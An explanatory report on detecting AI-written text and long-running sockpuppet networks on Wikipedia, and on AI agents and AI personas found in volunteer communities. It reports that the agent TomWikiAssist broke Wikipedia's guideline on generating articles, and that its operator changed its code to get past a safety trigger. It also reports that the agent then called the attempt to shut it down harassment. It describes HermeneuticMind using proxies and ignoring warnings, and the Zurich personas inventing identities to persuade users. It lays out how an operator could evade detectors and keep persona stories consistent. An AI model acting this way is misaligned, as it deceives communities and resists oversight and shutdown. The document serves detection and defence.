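The project's guide recommends starting with the suspicious sentences and checking whether their citations support them, as 林 (2026) reports in *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源*, an article for a Taiwanese news site. The next step is to check the same editor's other recent additions. The tool WikiBlame can show who added a passage. The guide also advises volunteers to talk to the editor first, since many people don't know the rules.

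### Leftovers from careless use

The most conclusive signs come from people who paste a chatbot's answer without reading it. One draft from August 2025 ended with an offer to help the user submit it to Wikipedia. An edit summary from June 2026 began with "Claude responded:" and then praised the user for "speaking their language". Other drafts contain unfilled blanks, such as one for a video channel's address.

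Some leftovers are less obvious. ChatGPT may add a tag with its own name to the web addresses it supplies. This nearly proves that someone used ChatGPT to find the source, but they may have written the sentence themselves. Chatbots also sometimes fill in the submission template wrongly, so some drafts arrive with a notice that a reviewer has already declined them. Their creators then ask the help desk why the reviewer gave no reason.

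Invented references also belong here, since a user who clicked on them would notice the problem. An ISBN, the number that identifies a book, contains a check digit calculated from the other digits, so software can detect many false ones. A DOI, a permanent identifier for a scholarly article, can be valid but lead to the wrong article. The advice page shows a ChatGPT answer about Ohm's law that cites a 1967 article by C. L. Fortescue, who had died more than 30 years earlier.

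Some absurd references come from human mistakes rather than chatbots. Between 2018 and 2023, a design flaw in Wikipedia's visual editor led many people to cite unrelated medical papers by accident. One of them cited a paper about rat livers in a list of Disney television films.

Software now looks for some of these leftovers. Since December 2025, a filter on English Wikipedia has logged edits that may contain AI text, and since September 2026 it has also logged citations that may come from a chatbot. That month, the visual editor also began warning users who paste text that still carries a chatbot's hidden data. This probably helps honest newcomers most. An operator with AI agents can use a simple program to remove such leftovers before saving.

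### Signs in the style

Chatbots tend to exaggerate how important things are. One article called the founding of Catalonia's statistics office "a pivotal moment in the evolution of regional statistics in Spain". Volunteers think this happens because language models usually produce statistically likely wording, and wording that states specific facts is less likely. A model may therefore call the inventor of the first train-coupling device "a revolutionary titan of industry" without mentioning the device.

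Word choice is another sign. People who write Wikipedia articles use plain words like "wrote", "used" and "died" more often than chatbots do, and are more likely to state that something "was the first" of its kind.

Edit summaries can reveal more than the article text. An experienced editor might write "ce" for "copy edit", while a chatbot writes a long summary assuring readers that the edit improved neutrality and sourcing. Chatbot summaries often mention what was left unchanged, as in one from July 2026 that ended with "while preserving the original meaning and technical details". People seldom describe what they didn't change, but a model may if its user told it to keep something.

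This could occasionally help editors work out who runs the accounts. If Harbourlight and Tarn62 both said in their summaries that they had preserved the paragraph about the firm's awards, that would suggest both had received the same instruction. Such a match is better evidence of a shared operator than the fact that a machine wrote both summaries.

The style of machine-written text changes as companies release new models. The advice page has a separate list of signs that newer models seldom produce:

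- statements such as "as of my last knowledge update", common in 2022 and 2023;
- refusals that begin with "as an AI language model";
- a section headed "Conclusion" at the end of an article;
- text that stops abruptly because the answer was too long;
- a strained avoidance of repeated words;
- heavy use of em dashes, which moved to this list in September 2026.

The newest models often use no em dashes. Some volunteers now find prose suspicious if it is punctuated only with commas and full stops, although part of that claim carries a "citation needed" tag. In October 2026 the most common signs included chatbot-style edit summaries, vague statements that two things are connected, and Markdown, a formatting code that many chatbots use but Wikipedia doesn't.

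The style of an editor who has relied on chatbots for years may have changed between 2023 and 2025 as the models changed. A group of personas might all change style in the same week because their operator switched models. But an update to a popular chatbot would also change the style of thousands of unconnected users.

Several popular signs of machine-written text don't work. Many people write with perfect grammar or in formal prose. Unsourced statements are also common in human writing, and more than 570,000 articles have tags for them, mostly from before chatbots existed. People also avoid repeating words, which Italian schools, for example, often teach pupils to do.

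The list is public, so an operator can give it to an agent with instructions to avoid everything on it. The agent might not follow them perfectly, but a volunteer who relied on the list would find much less machine-written text.

### Signs in the content

A chatbot that can search the web has less need to invent a source, but it may cite a real one that doesn't support the claim. In one example, a sentence about traditionalists' fondness for Edmund Burke cites page 12 of Barry Goldwater's *The Conscience of a Conservative*. A search of the book's text finds no mention of Burke.

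林 describes a similar case in the article on the beetle *Estola albosignata*. The German and French sources were real but off topic, and the French one was about a different species. Chatbots may also attribute a vague opinion to a named critic who never expressed it.

These errors are harder to hide by rewording, because polishing a sentence does not correct its source. But people misread sources too, so a bad citation is weaker evidence of AI than a pasted greeting. In either case, it is a good reason to correct the article.

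### What the rules allow

Deleting an article from English Wikipedia normally takes a seven-day discussion. In August 2025 its editors adopted a faster procedure for unreviewed AI-generated pages. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* quotes an editor who argued that volunteers had to be able to delete bogus content as quickly as others could generate it.

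heise online's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy* gives two grounds for using the procedure. The text may contain phrases in which a chatbot addresses its user, or the sources may be obviously invented or irrelevant. Both suggest that nobody checked the page before posting it. Wikipedians call this rule G15. A high score from an AI detector isn't enough to delete a page under it, and neither are the usual signs of style.

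A broader guideline followed on 24 November 2025. As Willison (2025) quotes it, editors should not use language models to generate new articles "from scratch". The guideline did not cover AI text that people added to existing articles.

The guideline of March 2026 closed that gap by also covering existing articles. More than 40 editors took part in the discussion and overwhelmingly supported the change, according to Reporters' Lab. Quartz reports a vote of 40 to 2. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the guideline, was worried about agents as well as people using chatbots, because an agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day".

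Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models makes exceptions for suggestions about an editor's own writing and, under separate rules, for translation from another language's Wikipedia. It requires more than signs of style before anyone imposes sanctions, since some people write like chatbots. Administrators should consider the editor's recent work and whether the text follows Wikipedia's main content policies.

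According to Wikipedia's page on presumptive removal of AI-generated content, an editor can restore removed text after checking that reliable sources support it and rewriting it where necessary.

The rules also let volunteers collapse a discussion comment that they suspect someone pasted from a chatbot. They could have hidden Tarn62's argument about the trade magazine this way without proving who wrote it. But if the marketing manager's agents left no obvious traces, volunteers would have to argue about style, which the rules treat as weak evidence.

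### How often people and detectors are right

Most people are bad at recognising machine-written text. The advice page cites three studies from 2025. Cheng and colleagues found that people did no better than chance. Fiedler and Döpke found that readers of excerpts from German theses recognised 57% of the AI texts and mistook about 36% of the human ones for AI. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer found that a group of experts recognised 90% of AI texts and wrongly flagged only 3.3% of human ones, while participants who rarely used language models did little better than chance.

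The value of these judgments depends on how common AI text is. In 2024, researchers at Princeton University used detection software on about 3,000 articles created on English Wikipedia that August. They estimated that about 5% involved AI. Some of these promoted businesses or political interests, while others were on harmless topics and AI had probably only helped with the writing.

If 50 of every 1,000 new articles are machine-written, the experts would recognise 45 of them and wrongly flag about 31 of the other 950, so around three in five of their accusations would be right. Readers who did as well as those in the German test would recognise about 29 and wrongly flag 342, so only one accusation in 13 would be right. Wikipedia's *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Guide* warns editors not to trust their own impressions too much, even though it puts the accuracy of heavy chatbot users at about 90%.

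The 5% figure is uncertain for the same reason. If the software had wrongly flagged 1% of human-written articles, about 30 of the roughly 150 flagged articles would have been false alarms.

Wiki Education has published more encouraging results for a detector called Pangram. Its staff ran the program on all 3,078 articles its participants had created since 2022. Pangram flagged 178, none of them from before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. In a separate test, researchers gave it student edits from 2015 up to the launch, without the dates, and it correctly classified all of them as human.

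The second test is good evidence that Pangram rarely flags ordinary human prose as AI-written, at least if it dates from before 2022. People may have picked up some of the chatbots' habits since then, which would make their writing harder to tell from AI text. The tests also don't show how much AI text Pangram misses, because nobody knew how many of the unflagged articles contained some. Wiki Education doesn't break down the results by first language, so they don't show whether Pangram makes more mistakes on writing by people who learned English later in life. Pangram's makers also gave Wiki Education free use of the service.

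Pangram wrongly flagged some bibliographies and outlines, which contain few complete sentences, so Wiki Education turned off the alerts for those exercises and began removing formatting before each check. Some participants protested that they had only used Grammarly, a writing assistant. In the experience of Wiki Education's staff, Grammarly's smallest corrections never triggered an alert, but its more advanced writing features did.

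None of this tests a detector against an operator who is trying to evade it. According to the advice page, paraphrasing, text from models the detector wasn't trained on, and even changes in spacing can mislead detectors. An operator can also run each comment through a detector before posting it and ask the model to rewrite it if the score is too high.

### Checking the sources

About half of Wiki Education's staff spent a month in the summer of 2025 reviewing the 178 flagged articles. Only 7% of the articles had invented sources, though the staff had expected to find many. More than two-thirds failed verification, meaning the cited source was real and seemed relevant but didn't contain the information. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed verification.

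A volunteer who only checked whether the sources existed would have passed about 93% of these articles. The staff don't report the same check on articles that Pangram hadn't flagged, so it is unclear how much worse the AI articles were than those by human beginners. The articles date from mid-2025 or earlier, and newer models may cite more accurately. But Lebleu still named misdescribed sources as a problem in an October 2026 interview, according to 林.

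Wiki Education then began checking participants' edits in near real time and emailing anyone whose text Pangram flagged. It received 1,406 alerts in the second half of 2025, 314 of them for live articles. Only 5% of participants added AI text to live articles, while staff had expected about 25% based on the earlier trend. The emails probably helped, but the forecast may also have been too high, and there was no comparison group to check it against.

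Many students insisted that they had written the flagged text themselves. Wiki Education found it more productive to discuss the sources than to discuss who wrote the text. If an instructor could confirm that the text was accurate and find each fact in its cited source, the text could go back into the article, even if AI had written it.

Wikipedia's volunteers can use the same approach on the software firm's article by asking Tarn62 for the relevant passage from the trade magazine. They can do this without knowing whether Tarn62 is a pensioner, a marketing manager or an agent. The advice page recommends asking editors about a suspicious reference, because an honest person can often explain the mistake or supply the right link. An agent could respond with an invented passage, so if the magazine is printed, the volunteers would ideally find a copy in a library.

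Checking claims against their sources takes far more time than recognising phrases that chatbots often use. A volunteer has made an AI tool to do the checking, but Lebleu acknowledges that it makes mistakes too, so someone still has to read the source when the answer matters.

The source may also be machine-written. *Sites d’infos générés par IA* (2026), a post from the French research-monitoring service LaLIST, reports more than 30,000 Wikipedia references to 2,187 French-language news sites that the publication Next had identified as largely AI-generated. A claim can match such a source exactly and still be false. The marketing manager could also publish his own site about the software industry and have his accounts cite it, so volunteers must also find out who runs a publication and whether they check their facts.

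Checking sources does more to keep false claims out of an article than to stop one person from voting several times in the discussion about it. If the trade magazine had been real and had contained four accurate pages on the firm, Tarn62's citation would have passed every check, and the marketing manager would still have had three votes in the discussion.

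## How long-running false identities are exposed, and what AI agents change

Source checking ended one of the longest known deceptions on any Wikipedia. For more than ten years, a contributor called Zhemao added invented Russian history to the Chinese edition. Sixth Tone's *She Spent a Decade Writing Fake Russian History. Wikipedia Just Noticed* reports that she created 206 articles, added to hundreds more and wrote several million words in all. She also ran at least four sockpuppets that lent each other credibility.

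Cases like hers are a useful benchmark for AI agents because they show how long a patient person can keep up a false identity and how others eventually discover it.

### The silver mine that never existed

Zhemao's profile described a diplomat's daughter with a degree in Russian history and a Russian husband. She used one sockpuppet to pose as a doctoral student at Peking University who knew her in real life. Another had edits dating back to 2010, although she had controlled it only since 2019. In at least one discussion, she used her accounts to talk to herself. Other editors believed her. They selected one of her pieces as a featured article, the site's mark of top quality, and a veteran editor gave her an award in early 2022.

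While looking for ideas in Russian history, a fantasy novelist called Yifan read about a great silver mine at Kashin, where some 30,000 slaves had supposedly worked. Kashin is a real town, but it never had such a mine. He found that the Russian Wikipedia articles on the same period were shorter than the Chinese ones or didn't exist, and that a footnote about medieval mining led to a paper on automated mining in the 21st century. He published his findings in June 2022.

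Yifan didn't need to compare accounts, so his method would have worked just as well if a different person had written each article. Volunteers had missed the hoax because they usually checked that an article had proper-looking sources, but seldom checked whether an obscure source supported the text.

In her apology, Zhemao said she was a housewife with a high-school education. She had invented most of the entries to fill gaps left by her first few. She worked alone and unpaid, so there were no payments to trace and no accomplices who could have informed on her.

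### The man with 335 articles

In late 2024, David Woodard, a fairly obscure American artist, had Wikipedia articles in more languages than any other subject, including every country and Wikipedia itself. In *The article in the most languages*, Grnrchst (2025) reviewed all 335 articles and found that established editors had independently written only six. The others came from an account called Swmmng, from IP addresses around the world, and from accounts that edited little else. Grnrchst counted as many as 200 accounts over more than a decade and came to believe that Woodard or someone close to him ran them. A sockpuppet investigation later confirmed that the accounts were linked to each other. The evidence linking them to Woodard is what they wrote about and how close to him they seemed to be.

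Swmmng created the article in at least 92 languages between August 2017 and March 2019, about one every six days. Users at various IP addresses were adding more, including one in South Korea who apparently wrote Pennsylvania Dutch. These users had been creating several articles a day, but they stopped on 11 March 2019, the day another editor asked Swmmng about the translations. Strangers in different countries would have had no reason to stop because somebody had questioned Swmmng.

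The operator later became more careful. Between December 2021 and June 2025, 183 accounts each created an article about Woodard in a different language edition of Wikipedia. Every account had a user page with a single picture, and many had fairly generic names. Each account made dozens of small edits to unrelated articles, created the Woodard article, made about a dozen more small edits and then stopped editing.

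Editors on any one wiki saw a newcomer who fixed a few things and wrote about an artist. An editor of the Wikipedia in Tumbuka, a language of southern Africa, had been overjoyed that the small community had apparently gained another native editor. Only someone who compared the wikis could see the pattern, but it was obvious to anyone who did, because all 183 accounts had followed the same routine for the same purpose.

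The operator also made ordinary mistakes. Swmmng apparently forgot to log in a couple of times in April 2018, which left IP addresses in Prague in the public edit histories. Two accounts uploaded pictures taken with the same model of Leica camera, and several wrote edit summaries in the same style. These details helped Grnrchst connect the accounts, but only after the number of languages had made people curious, and perhaps nobody would have looked if the operator had stopped at fifty.

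After Grnrchst posted a preliminary report, stewards, who are volunteers with powers on all of Wikimedia's wikis, deleted 235 of the articles. About a month after the full report, only 20 were left.

### Accounts grown for later use

The 183 accounts are an example of sock farming, the practice of building up accounts for later misuse or sale. The accounts can make software-generated grammar and spelling corrections during what Wikipedia's draft proposal on the practice calls the growth phase. Whoever later uses them relies on other editors to assume good faith.

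Older accounts may be worth more because they seem more genuine. Zhemao's second-hand account had a nine-year history before she took it over.

During the growth phase, investigators can find very little to object to, since correcting spelling mistakes is exactly what a new editor should do. The best clue is a group of accounts that start in the same way, make similar numbers of edits and then go quiet, even if each one looks fine alone. Grnrchst found almost no differences among the 183 accounts apart from the exact number of small edits. An operator with AI agents could easily have given the accounts different hobbies and kept some active for years, though agents that all receive the same instructions may still follow the same routine.

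### The candidate for administrator

Farmed accounts usually stay in the background, but one called Eostrix stood for administrator on English Wikipedia in October 2021. The vote was 123 to 1 in favour when the Arbitration Committee blocked the account as a sockpuppet of the editor Icewhiz. The committee wasn't unanimous, according to Artoria2e5, Bri and colleagues (2021) in *The sockpuppet who ran for adminship and almost succeeded*. One member had pursued the suspicion for quite some time, and the candidacy made it urgent.

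Hardly any of the evidence is public. Members of an outside discussion site said that Eostrix and Icewhiz both made the rare mistake of writing "all be it" for "albeit". If they were right and the committee relied on this, a spelling habit exposed an identity that the operator had spent two years building. One reader pointed out that publishing the mistake would help the operator avoid it next time.

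Several editors then asked whether checkusers should examine every candidate's connection data. Others objected that this would invade privacy, until somebody showed that stewards already used such data to verify election results. The objectors then argued that a check would not have exposed Eostrix, and that connection data doesn't help much without an earlier reason for suspicion. The second argument is the base-rate problem again, since nearly all candidates are honest.

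Readers of Artoria2e5 and colleagues also disagreed about whether Wikipedia or the operator had come out ahead. Some thought that a person who spends years on useful edits and is then caught has mostly helped Wikipedia. One of them estimated the work at more than 700 hours, assuming two minutes for each of 22,000 edits. Another replied that Eostrix had made only about 8,500 edits to articles and had used automated tools for 84% of them, which left about 48 hours of ordinary article editing. That reader thought the community had wasted far more time on the case than the operator had.

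The lower estimate is surely too low for the whole effort, because it leaves out comments in discussions and any time spent on the automated edits. Still, even before AI agents, a long public history did not necessarily take long to produce.

### People who edit for money

Operators who sell their services can be patient, but they have to deal with customers. The network that volunteers named Orangemoody, after the first account they found, approached people whose draft articles Wikipedia's reviewers had declined and offered to get the articles published for a fee. According to Slate's *Wikipedia bans 318 accounts for doing clandestine brand promotion* (2015), the network then asked for more money every month to maintain and defend the page. Its accounts made small edits first to become "autoconfirmed", a status that accounts get automatically after a few days and a handful of edits, and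 that lets them change some pages closed to newcomers.

Checkusers found activity from April to August 2015 and suspected that the operation had begun earlier. *Wikipedia Blocks 381 User Accounts For Dishonest Editing* (Price, 2015) gives the number of blocked accounts as 381, so Slate's headline probably transposes two digits. Editors also deleted 210 articles. Similarities between the accounts' edits suggested that one group was responsible.

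A similar investigation in 2013 had led to blocks on more than 250 accounts connected with Wiki-PR, a consulting firm that advertised its network of established editors and administrators. Former employees later said that another company started by Wiki-PR's founders continued to edit clients' articles.

French volunteers posed as customers seeking paid editing. The Signpost's *2019 Picture of the Year, 200 French paid editing accounts blocked* (2020) reports that they shut down more than 200 accounts and believed that eighty belonged to several public relations firms. This method doesn't depend on how the accounts write or where they connect from. A firm that wants business has to answer enquiries, and it can't easily tell a real client from a volunteer with a plausible story.

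Journalists uncovered two other cases. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Bell Pottinger targeted campaigner on Wikipedia* (2011) describes how a London public relations firm edited articles on subjects that interested its clients. Many of the edits concerned an armoured vehicle that one client made. When other editors warned readers that someone was altering an article for promotion, an account called Biggleswiki removed the warnings.

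The second firm, Portland Communications, is also in London. In January 2026 the journalist Claire Wilmot reported that Portland had used a contractor to edit Wikipedia deceptively for its clients over a decade. Portland responded that its policy is to strictly follow the guidelines of all social media platforms. Wilmot told Mantzarlis that Wikipedia's public records had provided a "huge body of evidence" to corroborate her sources' accounts.

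The suspected pro-Russian network of 86 accounts that edited the Russo-Ukrainian war article isn't a comparable case, although journalists covered it widely. Smallbones explains in *From Russia with WikiLove* that the researchers started with 89 editors of the article who were already banned and removed three bots, so their list doesn't show how anyone would have found the accounts originally.

### How the operators were caught

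| Case | Known extent | What brought it to light |
|---|---|---|
| Bell Pottinger, 2011 | Edits on several clients' interests | Journalists |
| Wiki-PR, 2013 | More than 250 accounts | Sockpuppet investigation |
| Orangemoody, 2015 | 381 accounts, at least five months | Similar edits and CheckUser evidence |
| French paid editors, 2020 | More than 200 accounts | Volunteers posing as customers |
| Eostrix, 2021 | One account, two years | A committee member's suspicion, possibly a spelling mistake |
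| Zhemao, 2022 | At least four accounts, over ten years | A reader who checked the sources |
| Woodard, 2025 | Up to 200 accounts, over ten years | Too many articles with one purpose |
| Portland, 2026 | A decade of edits | A journalist's sources |

In five of the eight cases, including all three deceptions that lasted about ten years, the decisive lead did not come from a slip in style or connection. The other three cases probably depended on similarities between accounts, although the evidence against Eostrix remains private.

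The table suggests that once an operator has avoided simple mistakes for several years, the main risk is exposure by journalists, customers or curious readers. The five-eighths share can't be generalized to all sockpuppet operators, because these are famous cases. Most of the almost 28,000 operators whom volunteers have identified were surely much less newsworthy, such as people who logged in to two accounts from the same home.

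Like Wikipedia's own records, the table leaves out everyone who was never caught. It also can't show how long the average deception lasts, because no one knows how long the ongoing ones will last.

There is a way to estimate how many networks are missing, if two groups of people look for them independently. Biologists use it to count fish: they catch some, mark them, release them, and see how many of the next catch carry a mark. For sockpuppet networks the formula would be:

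total ≈ (found by volunteers × found by journalists) / found by both

Suppose volunteers know of 40 long-running networks, journalists find 10, and 4 are on both lists. The estimate is 40 × 10 / 4 = 100 networks, of which the two groups together have found 46. The real number would probably be higher, because careless networks are easy for both groups to find, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate. Journalists also get many of their leads from Wikipedia's own investigations, so the two searches would be hard to keep independent. The method can't count networks that neither group has any chance of finding.

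### Keeping the story straight

Zhemao had to remember on which account she had claimed to be finishing a doctorate and on which she had claimed a Russian husband. She confessed out of remorse after a novelist discovered the silver mine she had invented. An AI agent won't feel remorse and confess, and it can keep each persona's details in a file and read them before every comment, for as many personas as its operator wants.

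How well this works over a year depends on how often an agent contradicts something its persona said earlier. Suppose each persona makes 1,000 edits a year, and the agent contradicts itself once in every 1,000 edits on average. One account would then have a 37% chance of getting through the year without a contradiction, and the chance that ten accounts would all do so is about 1 in 22,000. If the agent contradicted itself only once in 100,000 edits, the chance for all ten would be 90%.

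A short experiment can't tell these two agents apart. Even the worse one would write fifty comments without a contradiction 95% of the time. To measure its error rate, researchers would need many thousands of comments, preferably spread over months, with arguments, interruptions and questions about things the persona had said long before. They should also switch to a new version of the model halfway through, because an operator who runs personas for years will eventually have to change models.

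Somebody also has to notice the contradiction, and honest people misremember things too. If Okapi Jones says she learned to cite sources at university and later says a friend taught her, nobody should block her for it. It would be much more incriminating if Tarn62 complained about the leaking roof that Okapi Jones had described a month before. Two agents are likely to make that mistake if they read the same notes. The marketing manager can prevent it by giving each persona a separate file, but every persona still needs to know which article to defend.

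Another risk for the operator is that personas invented by one model may resemble each other. If he asks for ten ordinary hobbyists, he may get several retired teachers who like railways. He can change them if he notices the repetition. As with shared phrases, though, similar personas might only mean that two unconnected people used the same model.

Agents could also avoid the mistake of March 2019, when IP addresses around the world stopped editing after Swmmng was questioned. A nervous person stops everything at once, but the marketing manager could tell the questioned persona to reply politely while the others kept correcting commas. If he panicked and switched them all off, he would leave the same evidence, and more of it, because all the accounts would have been active until that hour.

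### Ten accounts for a year

The main practical difference is labour, and a rough calculation shows how much of it an agent saves. Companies usually charge for language models by the token, which is a short piece of text, often part of a word. The calculation assumes that:

- each of ten accounts makes 900 small edits a year and 100 larger ones, such as a comment in a dispute;
- a person needs 2 minutes for a small edit and 20 for a larger one, and costs $25 an hour;
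- an agent reads 30,000 tokens and writes 1,000 for a small edit, and ten times as many for a larger one;
- the model costs $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written;
- someone supervises the agents for an hour a week, also at $25 an hour;
- each account has its own internet connection, at $30 a month.

A person then needs about 63 hours a year per account, 30 for small edits and 33 for larger ones, or about 633 hours for all ten. The two estimates for Eostrix come to 24 and 367 hours a year, so the assumption is on the low side but not unreasonable. An agent's small edits cost 17.5 cents each and its larger ones $1.75, or about $330 per account.

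| Yearly cost of ten accounts | One person | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Editing | $15,800 | $3,300 |
| Supervision | none | $1,300 |
| Internet connections | $3,600 | $3,600 |
| Total | $19,400 | $8,200 |

The agents are cheaper, but only by a little more than half. Connections cost more than the writing, so even with a model at a tenth of the price, the total would still be about $5,200.

Neither total is much of an obstacle for a professional. One person interviewed for ISD's report had heard of fees around 10,000 for an article, but wasn't sure this was true, and said that such money could pay for a team to build up reputations. If the fee was in dollars, one article would pay for the agents and two would pay for the person, so professionals could already afford to build reputations slowly without agents.

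The calculation matters more for the marketing manager. He won't spend twelve hours a week for a year on ten invented people, whatever those hours are worth on paper, but he might spend one hour a week checking his agents' work. Agents may therefore mainly let people with small, local aims use methods that only obsessive or well-paid operators used before.

When an agent makes a farmed account's good edits, Wikipedia still benefits if they correct real errors. But the operator no longer has to work hundreds of evenings on them, so he loses much less when an administrator blocks the account, and he can soon start another.

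### Leaks, money and aims

Agents reduce the number of people who could expose an operation. At the rates above, running a hundred accounts by hand would take 6,333 hours a year, more than three full-time jobs, while the same operation with agents may need one supervisor. Each employee might quarrel with the boss, change sides or talk to a journalist, as Wiki-PR's former employees did.

Other people may still know about the operation. The arrangement that Wilmot reported involved a client, a public relations firm and a contractor. Agents could do the contractor's typing, but the client would still have paid for something and someone at the firm would still have ordered it. A company that supplies the model over the internet also receives the instructions for every persona. It could notice them, and it may have to produce them in a court case. The operator can avoid that by running a model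 on his own machines, but this takes more work and the personas may be less convincing.

Anyone who sells edits can still be exposed by people posing as customers. French volunteers did this in 2020 and could do the same to a firm that used AI agents. They would learn which article the firm had changed for them and which accounts had done it, and could then check what else those accounts had defended. This would not catch Zhemao, who had no customers, or a marketing manager editing for his own employer.

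Outside reporting may become more useful, because a journalist can start with a document or a witness and then check the page histories. Agents leave public edits as people do, and those edits remain even if the operator deletes the agents' notes. But the edits alone seldom identify anyone. Smallbones warns that no analysis of them could prove an editor's identity to the standard of a criminal court.

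The accounts' shared purpose can still expose them. Even if the 183 Woodard accounts had had 183 different styles, home countries and hobbies, the article would still have appeared in suspiciously many languages. The operator could have avoided this only by aiming for fewer languages. The marketing manager doesn't have this problem, because he wants only one article about one firm. If his three agents defend it in different words, from different internet connections, with real sources, they may look like three people who happen to think the article should stay. An investigator who suspected coordination might never be able to confirm it unless someone at the firm told her.

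## AI agents and AI-run accounts found in volunteer communities

The moderators of a large Reddit forum learned about a set of AI personas from the researchers who ran them. In 2026, volunteers and outside researchers found AI agents on Wikipedia, a small German-language wiki and several other sites. Most of those agents made little effort to pass as people, so they were much easier to recognise than the marketing manager's accounts would be.

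### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Each Reddit forum has its own volunteer moderators. On r/changemyview, which had 3.8 million users according to Ho (2025), people post an opinion and ask others to argue against it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team from the University of Zurich posted comments written by language models in these discussions to measure how persuasive the models were. The team did not tell the users or the moderators.

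*How Far Did They Go?* (2026), an analysis of the comments that the team later released, counts 34 accounts and 1,532 comments. The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* reports more than 1,700. The release may be missing some comments, but others can check only the lower figure.

The accounts invented personal histories to suit the argument. They posed as a male survivor of statutory rape, a trauma counsellor, a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, and a patient treated badly by a foreign hospital, according to the moderators' announcement reproduced in AI Incident Database's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (2025). Another model guessed the gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics of the person who had posted the opinion from their earlier posts, so that the reply could appeal to them personally.

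The researchers said they wrote none of the comments but read each one to make sure it wasn't harmful. The accounts were therefore AI personas under close human supervision rather than autonomous agents.

The moderators learned of the experiment in March 2025, when the researchers contacted them as a disclosure step in their university-approved study. As far as the announcement shows, nothing in the comments had alerted the moderators to it. *How Far Did They Go?* notes that the experiment was already over when moderators and users objected.

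Reddit's staff had caught more of the accounts than the moderators had. The researchers gave the moderators separate lists of the accounts that were still active and those that Reddit's staff had already removed for breaking the site's terms of service. The moderators published the names of the 13 active accounts. If there were 34 accounts in all, Reddit had removed about 21 of them, or roughly 60%.

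It is unclear how much credit Reddit deserves for removing the accounts, because the announcement doesn't specify which terms they broke or when Reddit removed them. Reddit may have recognised machine-written text, or its filters may simply have reacted to new accounts that posted unusually. Either way, the removals didn't alert the moderators to a connected group.

An operator can also plan for such losses by opening extra accounts. If 13 of every 34 accounts survive, the marketing manager would need to open about eight to have three left for the deletion discussion. This assumes that his accounts would survive at about the same rate as the researchers' did, and that removing one would not lead anyone to the others.

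The 13 published account names look a little suspicious side by side. Four have capital letters in odd places, such as "flippitjiBBer" and "jaKobbbest3", and two others end in 55. But many real Reddit users have strange names, and nobody had a reason to compare these 13 before the researchers sent their list, so the similarities are not evidence that the moderators should have spotted the accounts.

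The moderators found out months after people had read the comments, when they could do little about them. They filed an ethics complaint with the university and asked it to oppose publication. The university replied that it couldn't forbid publication, that the study's insights were important and that its risks were minimal. It formally warned the lead researcher and promised to scrutinize future experiments more strictly, including by coordinating with the communities involved.

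The moderators waited for this reply before telling their users on 26 April 2025. They locked the comments but left them up so people could see what had happened. Ho reports that Reddit called the experiment "improper and highly unethical". Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) says that the listed accounts were suspended.

Retraction Watch also quotes Cornell University researcher Sarah Gilbert, who asked whether people would still trust that they were not arguing with bots. Even a few bots can damage that trust, because users who know that a survivor's story may come from a language model have a reason to doubt real survivors too.

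### TomWikiAssist and a second suspect

TomWikiAssist started editing Wikipedia in the first week of March 2026, according to The Wikipedian. Volunteers flagged its writing on 6 March, less than a week after it started. The disputes that followed lasted about two weeks.

The agent wrote about AI safety and long-term forecasting. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* quotes a blog post in which the agent listed the articles "Long Bets", "Constitutional AI" and "Scalable Oversight" as its own work. The Wikipedian calls "Long Bets" a competent summary that might have passed a casual review. New articles on English Wikipedia get more than a casual review, because volunteers called patrollers look at every one. The agent would have avoided that particular check if it had only added sentences to existing articles.

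When editors raised the matter, the agent soon replied that it ran on Claude, Anthropic's language model, and used a program called OpenClaw to act on its own. It added a notice to its user page saying that an AI agent operated the account. Its articles broke the November 2025 guideline against using language models to generate new articles.

One editor then posted a string of characters that triggers a safety feature in Claude, and the agent stopped posting. A second editor blocked the account. Within a week, that editor returned to the agent's talk page, which the agent could still edit, and asked what the agent had been for. The agent replied at length a day later and gave what it said was its operator's full name.

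This was awkward for the volunteers, who are not allowed to reveal other people's identities and couldn't tell whether the name was correct. A language model might make up an operator's name as readily as a reference, so an agent's statement about who operates it is only a lead until other evidence supports it.

An editor posted the string again, but this time it had no effect. The agent then posted a complaint about the editors' conduct on its talk page. It wrote that "clanker", which one editor had called it, was a slur, that the attempt to shut it down was harassment, and that asking who operated it was an attack on a private person. It also asked any uninvolved editor to take the complaint to the administrators' noticeboard, where it was blocked from posting. Administrators removed its access to the talk page instead.

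One editor searched the public history of the agent's code and found that the operator had changed it between the two attempts to stop the agent. The string was a clever improvisation, but a community can't rely on it, because it helps only when editors know or guess which model the agent uses, and an operator who hears about it can prepare for it.

The agent then complained on its own blog and on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Gizmodo reports that the operator called the ban an overreaction and said he "might have suggested" that the agent write about it. The blog posts are therefore poor evidence of what an agent does without human direction. Some Wikipedia editors doubted that TomWikiAssist was an agent at all. One editor answered that a person pretending to be an agent should be handled the same way. The Arbitration Committee's 2005 ruling on sockpuppets used much the same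 reasoning.

On 19 March editors reported another suspected agent, HermeneuticMind. According to The Wikipedian, the account made machine-written edits to various articles, ignored warnings and used residential proxies, which route traffic through household internet connections. It stopped editing and was blocked, and it did not confess or complain.

HermeneuticMind is the more worrying of the two, although much less is known about it. Its operator apparently took some trouble to hide where the edits came from, and CheckUser might have shown only a series of unrelated home connections. Its writing and its failure to answer warnings still exposed it. An operator who was as careful with the writing and the warnings as with the connections would have left volunteers with less evidence.

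By then, editors had been discussing AI agents on one of Wikipedia's community pages for a month. One participant was willing to bet that anyone in the discussion could build an agent that would edit undetected. Nobody had tested this, and the two accounts that editors had found could not show whether it was true.

### Thousands of names on a small wiki

DseWiki, a German-language wiki for software developers, had been mostly inactive for years when AI agents from OpenAI began using it as a noticeboard in May 2026. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Wie OpenAIs Agenten ein Grazer Wiki übernahmen* that Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer, hosts the wiki in Graz, Austria, although headlines called it German.

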